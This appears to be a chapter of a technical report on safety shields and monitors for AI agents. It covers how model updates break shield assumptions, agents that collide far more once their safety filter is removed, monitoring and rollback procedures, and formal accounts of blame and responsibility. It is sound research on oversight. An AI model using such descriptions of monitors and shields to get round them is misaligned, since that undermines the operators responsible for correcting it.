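An update to one agent can also invalidate another agent's shield. When agents make promises in a fixed order, A's shield may permit more actions because B promises to stop short of the crossing. If a shield on B enforces that promise, A's shield stays valid when B is retrained. But if the designers only observed that version 1 of B always braked, version 2 may drive on, and A's shield will not prevent the collision.

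*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, handles such dependencies by recording which agents rely on which. If one agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running.

Thresholds are a less visible problem, because a limit on the risk of each action still lets the risk of a whole mission depend on the agent's behavior. In the earlier four-step example, suppose version 1 takes the action with an 8% chance of harm once per mission, and version 2 takes it at every step. The same shield permits both, but version 1 comes to harm in 8% of missions and version 2 in 28%.

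Robot experiments show that the risk remaining under a shield can vary considerably. *CarryOn* (2026) tested one shield on three policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and violations still occurred in 17.2%, 22.7% and 26.1% of episodes. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter with an exact simulator made every combination of policy and benchmark safer, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, but the share of safe episodes was 96.4% in one combination and 63.4% in another. An operator who tuned a threshold on the old version of an agent therefore has to measure the violation rate again on the new version.

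### Agents that depend on their shield

A shield also affects what the agent learns, because an agent that never crashes in training gets no experience of crashing. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which is risky. Some shields only blocked dangerous moves, while others also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked move. They then tested each trained agent in 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

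| Training | Wins without a shield in use | Wins with a shield in use |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents played about equally well with a shield. Without one, the agent that had crashed during training did best, and the penalties closed only part of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty comes too many moves before the crash for the agent to connect the two. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

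Carr and colleagues got a more favourable result when they removed a shield during training. They used six small grid tasks in which the agent only partly observes its surroundings, and switched the shield off after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. Agents that never had a shield averaged 1,023 violations across the tasks after learning, compared with 502 when the shield was switched off suddenly and 5 when its probability of acting fell slowly to zero. Agents that kept the shield had none.

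The difference from Snake probably lies in the tasks. In some of the grid worlds, an agent without a shield almost never reaches the goal by chance, so it has little to learn from. The agents also continued to train after losing the shield, and the gradual switch-off let them experience some penalties while the shield still prevented most accidents. Carr and colleagues propose removing shields that are too strict, in settings where a violation is "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

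These are older results on small problems, but a recent experiment found even stronger dependence on the filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), agents trained with one common algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed, compared with 8.0% for another algorithm. The paper attributes this to action aliasing, in which the filter turns many different unsafe proposals into the same movement, so the rewards don't show the agent which proposals were bad. An extra training step that taught the network to imitate filtered behaviour eliminated collisions in the three-agent training setting, but with 16 agents they still occurred in 2% to 13% of episodes.

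An agent's dependence on its filter does no harm as long as the same filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, provided the filter prevents every violation and blocks no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent learns strategies that avoid being overridden.

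Providers usually train a new version of an agent without the customer's shield. In the simulated tasks of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that received a shield only after training had no unsafe runs, but they performed worse than agents trained behind it because their learned strategy could conflict with the shield. An updated agent may therefore be as safe as its predecessor but less useful. Some designs switch the shield off when its assumptions fail, which is more dangerous if the agent depends on the shield, because it may never have learned to avoid the harm itself.

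### Adopting a new version

Hosted language models can change without announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. In the paper's own tests, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The cause could be a silent change or ordinary randomness, and the customer has no way to tell which.

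Three proposals from 2026 can be combined into one procedure:

1. Fix the version. The operator records the exact model, prompt and tools, and a program compares them with what is actually running. Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend the agent if even its prompt differs from the registered one.
2. Keep the new version out of service until it has passed the remaining steps. Under the rules of Narayanan and Nagaraj, a provider's new release suspends the agent immediately, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk classes.
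3. Compare the new version with the assumptions behind the shield. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, check whether the existing software can still call a new robot skill, whether current rules cover everything it can do, and whether the system can still recover if it fails. The speed of 3 m/s should come to light here.
4. Test it against a behavioural contract, a list of requirements with thresholds. An example from Chishti and colleagues requires a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting in every output and no security violations. Each category needs its own score, since a better average can hide a failure in one of them.
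5. Try it in a sandbox, then in a shadow run, where the new version receives live inputs while the old one stays in control.
6. Activate it under monitoring and keep the old version ready for a rollback.

Qin and colleagues tested a staged procedure of this kind on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of updates. Immediate replacement gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged procedure had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. The shadow run revealed 40% of the regressions, which the sandbox had missed. Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour deteriorated after activation. With a hosted model, rollback also requires the provider to keep offering the old version.

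Monitors also need new baselines when the agent is updated. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare an agent's written reasoning with a sample that people approved earlier. A new version may phrase its reasoning differently, so they replace the sample and recompute the alarm threshold. The calculation is easy to get wrong. In their simulation, a common shortcut caused the monitor to flag about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk class. The simulation used artificial data, and we don't yet know how well the monitor works on real agents.

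Contract tests can miss rare violations. An agent that violates a contract in almost 3% of runs still has a 5% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts three to five times each, chose their thresholds by intuition and list the necessary number of runs as an open question. A worst-case shield's proof covers the rules it enforces, but operators have only tests and monitoring for the agent's other behaviour.

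### Changing the rules themselves

Operators also update the specification. A program can compute a new shield for it, but a state that was safe under the old rules may lie outside the new winning region. If the operator switches to the wet-floor shield while robot A is at 1.3 m, the new shield has no safe action. The old shield therefore has to stay active until the robot reaches a state in the new winning region, as in the handover that Corsi and colleagues use for new obstacles.

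Rules for language-model agents accumulate as new kinds of failure appear. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns each of an agent's actions into a record with fixed fields, such as the tool, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. Each rule allows or refuses actions that meet a condition on these fields. When feedback shows that some decisions were wrong, a language model proposes adding, deleting or rewriting rules, but it cannot put these changes into force.

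A program then rejects any set of rules that contains a conflict, meaning two rules with opposite decisions that both apply to some possible action. In the shop, "allow refunds for damaged goods" conflicts with "refuse refunds above 100 euros without approval", because both apply to an unapproved 250-euro refund for a damaged lamp. The program can find the conflict before any customer requests such a refund, since the fields have a limited set of values.

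Next, the program replays old decisions. Suppose a fraudster obtained a refund to a stranger's account, and the language model proposes refusing every refund to an account other than the one that paid. The replay would show that this rule also refuses honest customers whom the shop had rightly refunded after their old account closed. VEPA scores each candidate set on how many failures it repairs and how many correct decisions it preserves, and chooses the set whose lower score of the two is highest, so an update can still undo some correct decisions. If some refusals must never be reversed, engineers would have to make preserving them a hard condition, like the absence of conflicts.

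A rule that passes these checks still has no effect until enough evidence supports it. VEPA estimates the rule's error rate from labelled cases and activates the rule only if a cautious upper estimate is below a threshold. With no prior information, a threshold of 10% and a 95% limit, a rule needs 28 supporting cases if no case contradicts it, and 44 if one does. An active rule stops applying if later cases contradict it too often. Earlier cases also count, so a rule about a common situation may take effect at once. A rule against a rare and severe harm could wait years for enough cases, so people would have to approve it directly.

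Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on a mixed stream of cases from three benchmarks. Its F1 score, which here balances accuracy on actions to allow and actions to refuse, reached about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best competing system. Removing the program that checks proposed rules lowered the score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03. In separate tests on each benchmark, the active rules eventually covered 80% to 89% of actions. The rest need a fallback, such as a language model's judgement.

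The rules are deterministic, but a language model fills in some of the fields they read, so updating that model can change which rule applies to an action even if the rules stay the same. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the language model with a different one, VEPA kept its lead over the other systems. That result concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether individual decisions changed. To find out, an operator would have to replay the old decisions after updating this language model too.

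## Tracing a harm to the agent, the shield, the environment model or the specification

A shielded system can still cause harm. The shield's code may contain an error, its rules may be incomplete, or the floor or the agent may have changed since the engineers computed the shield. Each cause needs a different repair, but they can look the same to a bystander. Suppose staff report four collisions involving robot A at the crossing. Each time, A's network had proposed Go at 1.1 m.

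- Code error: a programmer made the shield test $d \geq 1.0$ instead of $d - 0.2 \geq 1.0$, so it allows Go at 1.1 m. A brakes only at 0.9 m, stops 0.1 m past the edge and collides with B.
- Wet floor: the shield applies Brake at 1.1 m, but A slides 0.9 m past the edge and collides with B.
- Pedestrian: B has already committed to a stop, so the shield lets A drive on. A hits a person who is walking through the crossing.
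- Rear collision: the shield applies Brake, and A stops 0.1 m short of the crossing. A third robot, C, is following with a gap of 0.8 m. It starts to brake half a second after A and hits A at 0.9 m/s.

### What the log has to contain

An investigator can tell these accidents apart if the system records every decision. The entries for the decision at 1.1 m would look like this:

| Accident | Assumed state of B | Proposed action | Shield's verdict | Executed action | A's speed 0.1 s later |
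|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | Driving | Go | Allow | Go | 2.0 m/s |
| Wet floor | Driving | Go | Replace with Brake | Brake | 1.9 m/s |
| Pedestrian | Braking | Go | Allow | Go | 2.0 m/s |
| Rear collision | Driving | Go | Replace with Brake | Brake | 1.8 m/s |

An investigator can tell the code error from the pedestrian accident only by the assumed state of B. Only the speed reading distinguishes the wet floor from the rear collision. Without a record of the proposed action, nobody could tell whether the network or the shield had chosen Brake. If the executed action differs from the verdict, the fault lies between the shield and the motors.

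*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar reason for recording attempts. In its example, two robots have to lift a package together. If only one tries, a record of successful actions shows that no lift took place, but not why. Separate records of each robot's attempts show which one did not help.

The log should record the state that the shield assumed, even if that state was wrong. The investigator needs another source, such as a ceiling camera, to check it. The log should also list the versions of the agent, the shield, the environment model and the specification. Without them, the investigator cannot rerun the decision or notice that someone installed a faster robot without updating the shield.

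### Five questions

1. Did the run violate the specification? A program can replay the log and check. If the answer is yes, either the shield or its model failed, or the run began in a state from which no shield could have prevented the harm.
2. Did the shield allow an action that its own rules forbid? The investigator recomputes the table for the logged versions and looks up the logged state. At 1.1 m with B still driving, the correct table forbids Go.
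3. Did reality leave the environment model? The ModelPlex test, which checks measurements against the model, also works on stored data, and the wet-floor reading of 1.9 m/s fails it. A false sensor reading also counts as a yes here.
4. Does the specification leave out the harm? At the crossing, it covers only the case in which both robots enter.
5. Did the block itself cause the harm? The investigator reruns the model with the proposed action in place of the shield's replacement.

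To answer the last question, the investigator needs to know what everyone else would have done. In the rear collision, B's log records that B braked at 1.1 m, at the same moment as A. If A had gone on, it would have crossed safely and C would not have hit it. That hypothetical run is one of the six harmless ones that A's shield excludes. In the wet-floor rerun without the block, A enters the crossing at 2 m/s instead of 1.3 m/s, so the block made the collision less severe.

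| Question | Code error | Wet floor | Pedestrian | Rear collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run violate the specification? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Did the shield break its own rules? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did reality leave the model? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does the specification leave out the harm? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the block cause the harm? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Would the harm have happened if the network had proposed Brake? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

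The rear collision shows why the investigator should keep looking after finding one fault. Adding rear collisions to the specification would not be enough, because the engineers would also have to change the fallback, perhaps to gentler braking that begins earlier.

The last row concerns the agent. On the wet floor and in the rear collision, the network's proposal made no difference, because the shield applied Brake anyway. In the other two accidents, a better proposal would have prevented the harm. Retraining the network would still leave the code error in place for the next bad proposal.

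### When the rule is at fault

Programmers have automated part of this search with software contracts, which state what a component requires from others and what it promises in return. Programs usually check contracts while they run, which slows them considerably (Keil and Thiemann, 2017, *Static Contract Simplification*). When a check fails, the system blames a component. Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues (2011) argue in *Correct Blame for Contracts* that correct blame can greatly shorten the search for a bug. If a contract required the shield to return only actions from its table, the system would blame the shield for the code error at once.

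A contract can itself contain a mistake. Suppose a braking planner receives a function that returns the floor's grip at a given distance ahead and accepts only distances of zero or more. The contract's final check on the plan calls this function with −0.1 m. *Complete Monitors for Behavioral Contracts* (Dimoulas, Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen, 2012) compares ways of handling such cases. The "lax" method can miss the violation, while the "picky" method may blame an uninvolved component, here the planner. A third method, "indy", treats the contract as a separate party and blames it.

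The contract is also at fault in the pedestrian accident, since the network, the shield and the model all did what their rules required. But indy blames a contract only when the contract breaks another rule. If a contract omits pedestrians, no check fails, so a person still has to ask whether the specification covered the harm.

Blame does not always point to the bug either. In *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020) tested whether blame leads programmers to the bug and concluded that it "mostly" does.

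### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a protective system on an Airbus A330 injured people on board. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs the accident. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 ft on its way from Singapore to Perth. Its flight control computers worked somewhat like a shield, pushing the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became high enough to risk a stall.

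Three units supplied the angle, and the computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value deviated too far, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings as valid. Unit 1 began to send false spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second period, and another was present when it ended. The computers averaged the false 50.6° with the true 2.3°, got about 26° and commanded a dive. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls did not affect the aircraft's pitch. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

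The ATSB found that the computers' commands fitted the system's logic. However, the environment model no longer matched reality, because the software treated the readings after 1.2 seconds as valid. In its safety analysis, Airbus had listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract and classed it as "hazardous", but the engineers had identified only one possible cause, a simultaneous failure of two units. The aircraft was in no danger of stalling, so the intervention itself caused the injuries.

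Whether the run violated the specification depends on which specification the investigator uses. This was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours. That rate was within the range that certification guidance accepted for hazardous effects, but Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than one event per billion hours.

Because of gaps in the records, Airbus had to simulate the flight to find the angle on which the computers had acted, looking for values that reproduced the recorded movements of the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail. The ATSB also could not determine exactly why the design checks of 1991 and 1992 had missed the flaw, partly because little information was available nearly 20 years later.

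The crew had two minutes between the first spikes and the dive. They could have prevented the dive only by switching off the air-data part of unit 1, but they had no warning or procedure to prompt this. The ATSB judged that nobody could reasonably have expected them to do it. By December 2008, Airbus had issued a procedure, and another crew that encountered the same fault switched the unit off after 28 seconds.

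The ATSB lists contributing factors and does not assign blame. Contributing factors are roughly the events and conditions without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. Here they included the software flaw, the incomplete safety assessment, the faulty unit and its ineffective self-tests, and more than 60 seated passengers not wearing seat belts. Airbus redesigned the software and, according to the ATSB's *AO-2008-070-SI-04* (2011), added the lessons to its guidance for system designers.

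### Backups that would have acted anyway

Contributing factors of this kind rest largely on the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same harm. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) retells a story by the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, so by the but-for test neither throw was a cause.

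Investigators will meet this problem because engineers often build backups into safety systems. Suppose robot A also has a proximity sensor that stops the robot 0.1 s later if nothing else has. In the rear collision, A would have stopped even without the shield's Brake, and C would still have hit it. By the but-for test, the shield did not cause the collision.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causes that handles such cases. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes, $X = x$ is a cause of the harm $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

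1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
2. There is some other value $x'$ and some set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that $[X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$. In words, the harm disappears if $X$ changes while $W$ stays as it actually was.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

In the rear collision, the sensor never triggered. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the shield's Brake, A drives on and C does not hit A, so the shield's Brake is a cause and the sensor is not.

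Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to this step. It requires a world in which Billy throws but his rock does not hit the bottle, and nobody could choose that as an action. They also point out that if two assassins shot someone at the same moment, morality and law would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. Their method is to find the smallest group that could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept the same strategy. For the bottle, this group is Suzy and Billy, who share responsibility equally.

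At the crossing, the group would be the shield and the sensor, so the sensor would get half the responsibility for a stop it never made. This is an odd account of what happened, but it is more useful to an engineer, because repairing only the shield would lead to the same collision 0.1 s later. Halpern's definition is better for reconstructing the event, and the group definition is better for deciding what to change.

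### Degrees and shares of responsibility

Several parties often contribute to a harm, and researchers have proposed ways to quantify how responsible each one is. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes after which the party's own choice would have decided the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter's degree of responsibility for the victory is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, it is 1/6, because five others would first have to switch.

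Suppose the shield takes the majority verdict of three floor sensors. If two of them wrongly report a dry floor, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all three do, each has a degree of only 1/2. An error shared by all three thus lowers each sensor's degree, although it is the more serious fault for the engineers.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also takes into account what a party knew. It is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the party considered possible. If an operator thought there was a 10% chance the floor was wet, and releasing the robots would have decided the outcome only in that case, the degree of blame is 0.1.

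Baier and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group can be responsible, always choosing the smallest group that qualifies:

- Forward responsibility: before the run begins, the group has a strategy that prevents the harm in every possible run.
- Strategic backward responsibility: at some point in the actual run, the group had such a strategy, given what it knew then.
- Causal backward responsibility: the group could have prevented the harm if it had known what the others were going to do.

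The Qantas crew fit only the causal definition, since they could have switched off the unit but could not have known that this would help. Baier and colleagues also prove that, if the players never forget their own past actions and observations, a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every harmful run and no smaller group does. So if designers have proved that A alone can always prevent a collision, an investigator who uses the same model will find A strategically responsible after any collision. The result does not cover collisions caused by a wet floor that the model omits.

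Baier and colleagues split responsibility within a group using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each player adds on joining the group, over all possible joining orders. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to systems that involve chance. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

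For each group, let $v$ be the crash probability if the group's members act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent a crash:

$$v(\{1,2\}) = 1, \quad v(\{1\}) = 0.6, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.2, \quad v(\varnothing) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12 .$$

Car 1's failure to brake adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the crash probability if it is counted first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.64. Car 2's failure adds 0.08 or 0.4, for an average of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because a crash would have been that likely even if both had braked. The car with the better brakes gets the larger share because its braking was more likely to prevent the crash.

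With the same formula, robots A and B get 1/2 each if neither brakes on the dry floor. On the wet floor, a collision from 1.5 m is certain whatever they do, so both shares are zero. The formula divides responsibility only among the players in the model, so the person who mopped the aisle gets no share unless the investigator adds that person as a player.

A share of blame can also give an agent the wrong incentive. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that an agent's Shapley share can grow after the agent switches to a policy that improves the team's result. The Banzhaf index, a related measure, can assign more blame than the total loss. The paper proposes a method that avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned.

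Investigators rarely know a learned agent's exact policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this uncertainty should never increase the agent's blame, and they adapt the blame measures accordingly. In their experiments, methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

### Evidence of intention

These measures do not distinguish an agent that rarely drives into danger from one that does so at every opportunity. Cano Córdoba's thesis proposes a retrospective analysis of intention for this purpose. It models the surroundings with probabilities and compares three numbers for a given state: the lowest probability of harm that any way of acting can achieve, $P_{\min}$, the highest, $P_{\max}$, and the probability under the agent's own policy, $P_\pi$. From these it computes

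$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}} .$$

Agency measures how much the agent could influence the outcome. The intention quotient is 0 if the agent acted as safely as possible and 1 if it did everything it could to cause the harm. Suppose a pedestrian is in the crossing and A is 1.5 m away. The probability of hitting the pedestrian is 0 if A always brakes and 0.8 if it never brakes, because the pedestrian may step aside. A network whose policy leads to a probability of 0.2 has an intention quotient of 0.25.

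On the wet floor, a collision is certain from 1.5 m, so agency is zero and the quotient is undefined. When there is too little evidence, the method generates similar scenarios and also analyses the agent's behaviour in those. Here, an investigator could examine how the same network behaves on a dry floor.

A high quotient describes an agent's behaviour, and calling it "intention" overstates what it shows. A network without a camera may drive at a pedestrian exactly as it drives through an empty crossing. Comparing the two scenarios would show that the pedestrian did not affect its choices.

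The investigator also has to compute the quotient from the actions the agent proposed, since the executed ones include the shield's corrections. If the agent trained behind a shield that replaced its unsafe actions, it may never have learned to stop proposing them, and a high quotient would then reflect how the engineers trained the agent.

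## Whether responsibility moves to the shield's designer

When investigators trace a harm to a network or a shield, they have found a program, and a program cannot apologise or pay damages. They then look for a person behind it, and the shield's designer is an obvious candidate. The argument for holding the designer responsible has three premises:

1. For every action that the shield covers, the shield has the last word.
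2. The designer chose the shield's rules, environment model, risk threshold and fallback.
3. Whoever controls an outcome and can foresee it is responsible for it.

These premises imply that the designer is responsible for the harms that the shield allows or causes. But each premise is true only within limits, and outside those limits other people may be responsible for the harm.

### What having the last word means

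The shield at the crossing chooses between Go and Brake for robot A. It does not control where A starts, how fast A drives or when somebody mops the aisle. Depending on how it is built, a shield may only be able to turn Go into Brake, or it may be able to replace any action with any other.

Mohsen and Naumov count the parties who could have prevented a harm. In their terms, a process ensures peer $k$-oversight if at least $k$ parties are counterfactually responsible along every path to harm. A process without responsibility voids ensures 1-oversight.

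In the paper's main example, six factories each have to dump one load of pollutant into one of three lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if it receives four loads. Each lake is next to four of the factories. If one AI agent decides for all six, it is the only party responsible when fish die. Suppose one agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can put one load into each lake, and the other can then add at most two to any lake, so either can save all the fish alone. This process ensures 2-oversight, which protects the lakes against one faulty or malicious agent.

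Mohsen and Naumov's definition applies directly to shields, although they do not discuss them. A shield that starts in its winning region has a strategy to avoid harm from the first step, so it is responsible along every path to harm. Such a path exists only if the shield departs from its strategy, for example because of a code error. In the crossing, the robots start at 1.5 m and only robot A has a shield, which passes on or replaces the actions that A's network proposes. Applying the definition to this case gives the following counts.

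| Shield on robot A | Responsible for a collision on the dry floor | Responsible on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2: A's network and B | 0 |
| Can only impose Brake | 3: A's network, B and the shield | 0 |
| Can replace any action | 2: B and the shield | 0 |
| Cannot fail | No collision can happen | 0 |

With a shield that can only impose Brake, a collision on the dry floor requires three failures: the network keeps proposing Go, the shield allows it, and B drives on. If the shield can replace any action, the network can no longer guarantee anything, because a faulty shield could turn every Brake into Go. A's network is therefore no longer counted. On the wet floor no party can prevent the collision, so every count is zero.

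In the last row, the shield is modeled as fixed machinery that always follows a correct table, so no path leads to a collision on the dry floor and no party is counted as responsible. The shield can be counted only if the model allows for its failure. The count also depends on how the model divides the parties. If one company controls both robots and the shield, they count as one party instead of three.

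When parties act in turn, at most one of them can be responsible for "seeing to" the harm, by removing the last chance to avoid it. If the shield acts after B in each round, it removes that chance when it lets A's third Go through, but if B acts last, B removes it. So the shield may have the last word on A's actions and still not be responsible for the collision in this sense.

### Does somebody have to be a dictator?

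A theorem by Naumov and Tao seems to imply that a shield needs far more power before anybody can be responsible. They call a party a dictator at a point in the process if it can guarantee either outcome from there. A process is an elected dictatorship if every path passes through a point where some party is a dictator. They prove that, with two possible outcomes and full information, a process has no voids if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

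However, the theorem requires a responsible party for good outcomes as well as bad ones. On the dry floor, neither robot can guarantee a collision while the other can still brake, so the crossing has no dictator. Each of its 45 harmless runs therefore counts as a void, since nobody could have guaranteed a collision. Designers who care only about harm can ignore these voids. All 36 collisions have responsible parties, and a shield that can only brake adds another responsible party without becoming a dictator.

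A central shield that could replace any action by either robot would be a dictator at the start, since it could force both to stop or both to drive on. It would also be the only responsible party, because neither network could guarantee any outcome through its proposals. The extra power does not make the crossing safer, and it removes two parties that could have prevented a collision.

The theorem also depends on there being only two outcomes. Naumov and Tao give a process with three outcomes in which one party can prevent any particular outcome but nobody can guarantee a particular one. A specification that distinguishes light collisions from severe ones would also have three outcomes.

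The opposite worry is that three responsible parties are too many. Diffusion of responsibility invites mutual blame, and Jiang and Naumov also warn of the bystander effect, where everybody leaves it to somebody else to intervene. Learned agents can show something similar when they come to depend on their shield, as in the Snake experiments. A's network still counts as responsible because it can choose Brake, but it may have become less likely to do so. Engineers who know that a shield will catch the network's mistakes may also test the network less carefully. The count of three therefore measures how many parties could prevent a collision, but not how reliable each of them is.

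### From the shield to the people who made it

The analysis can find a person responsible only if the tree includes the designers' decisions. Suppose the robots start 2.5 m from the crossing on a wet floor, and the designer has to enter a stopping distance of either 1.0 m or 2.0 m. The shield then follows its table without error and can only impose Brake. It brakes too late if the designer enters 1.0 m, but A stops in time if the designer enters 2.0 m. Because the designer could have prevented the collision, the designer replaces the shield among those counted as responsible, alongside A's network and B.

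This holds even if the designer did not know the floor's condition, and even under the stricter definition that requires a party to know its strategy. A stopping distance of 2.0 m prevents the collision on both floors, so the designer did not need to know which floor the robots would meet.

In an example from Naumov and Tao, a dean can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, so none is responsible for it. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the question either way. In the same way, a designer who could have ruled out a collision remains responsible after leaving the choice between Go and Brake to a machine.

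In practice, though, "the designer" is often several people. One writes the specification, another makes the environment model, a third builds the shield, and an operator sets its thresholds. In the accidents at the crossing, the code error is the builder's, the wet floor missing from the model is the model-maker's, and the pedestrian missing from the specification is the specification author's.

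This division of labour can create its own responsibility void. The shield works only if all four people do their jobs correctly, and none of them can guarantee that the others will. Under the counterfactual definition, if they work independently, none of them is responsible for a faulty shield, not even the one who made the mistake. Clemency for a prisoner is a similar case because it requires the support of both a board and a governor. The person who made the mistake is still responsible for seeing to it that the shield was faulty, because the mistake alone was enough to make it faulty.

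Companies can close this void by giving one person the final decision on release. Jiang and Naumov use a salsa competition to illustrate how the order of decisions matters. A woman and two men on a team each pick a costume, and the woman's colour has to match at least one man's. If she chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team breaks the rule. A release manager who sees the finished shield and can keep the robots parked is in a similar position, because refusing release prevents the collision whatever mistakes the others made.

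If a board decides by majority vote, the responsibility void may return. Mohsen and Naumov describe three agents who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote ensured its death, yet most people would hold all three responsible. A further definition, best-effort responsibility, captures this judgement because it applies to anyone who did not do what would have given the cat its best chance. Mohsen and Naumov point out that the definition makes sense only when everybody acts once and at the same time, as members of a release board do when they vote.

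Sometimes a designer could not have prevented the harm but could have prevented the void. Suppose a site planner must start the robots at either 1.5 m or 2.5 m on the wet floor, cannot cancel the trip, and has no shield to install. From 1.5 m, the collision is certain and neither robot is responsible. From 2.5 m, each robot could stop in time, but the networks might still drive on. The planner therefore cannot guarantee safety, but both robots would be responsible for any collision. A planner who chooses 1.5 m has what Mohsen and Naumov call second-order responsibility, because nobody was responsible for the harm but the planner could have ensured that somebody would be. This notion fits design-time responsibility guarantees well, since they also guarantee that somebody will be responsible for any harm.

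Adding the designer to the tree does not remove anybody else from it. Amer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by ethical argument. They distinguish the policymaker, who has to justify the purpose of a rule, from those who write the rule, enforce it or use the system. One person may have several of these roles. Perfect enforcement cannot show that a rule was worth enforcing, so a specification author remains answerable even if the shield never makes a mistake. Companies cannot discharge their responsibility by pointing out that they installed guardrails or that perfect guardrails are impossible, although Amer and colleagues proved a version of the second claim.

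### How much the designer has to foresee

Control alone is a poor test of blame. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. Under the counterfactual definition, the uncle is responsible because he could have avoided the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver is not, because he could not have prevented it at that moment. Many people would hesitate to blame the uncle for obeying the traffic light. A shield that brakes in front of another robot raises the same difficulty.

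The test also covers too many harms, because any designer who can refuse release could have prevented every harm the robots cause, including harms nobody could have imagined. The foresight requirement is meant to exclude these, but people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing how it will come about. Before the Qantas accident, the engineers had listed a dangerous nose-down command but had identified only one of its causes.

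Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give a similar case from American healthcare. A program selected high-risk patients for extra care and used past spending as its measure of need. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not foresee that this measure would produce it.

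A designer's responsibility should depend on whether a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the hazard. This test is more useful than requiring foresight of the exact mechanism, which would rarely make designers responsible for anything, or foresight that something might go wrong, which would always make them responsible. For example, a designer who visits a warehouse and asks about its cleaning schedule will learn that the floor is sometimes wet, but may not learn that a machine will one day leak oil. After a runtime monitor reports that the floor no longer fits the model, the operator cannot claim ignorance of either hazard.

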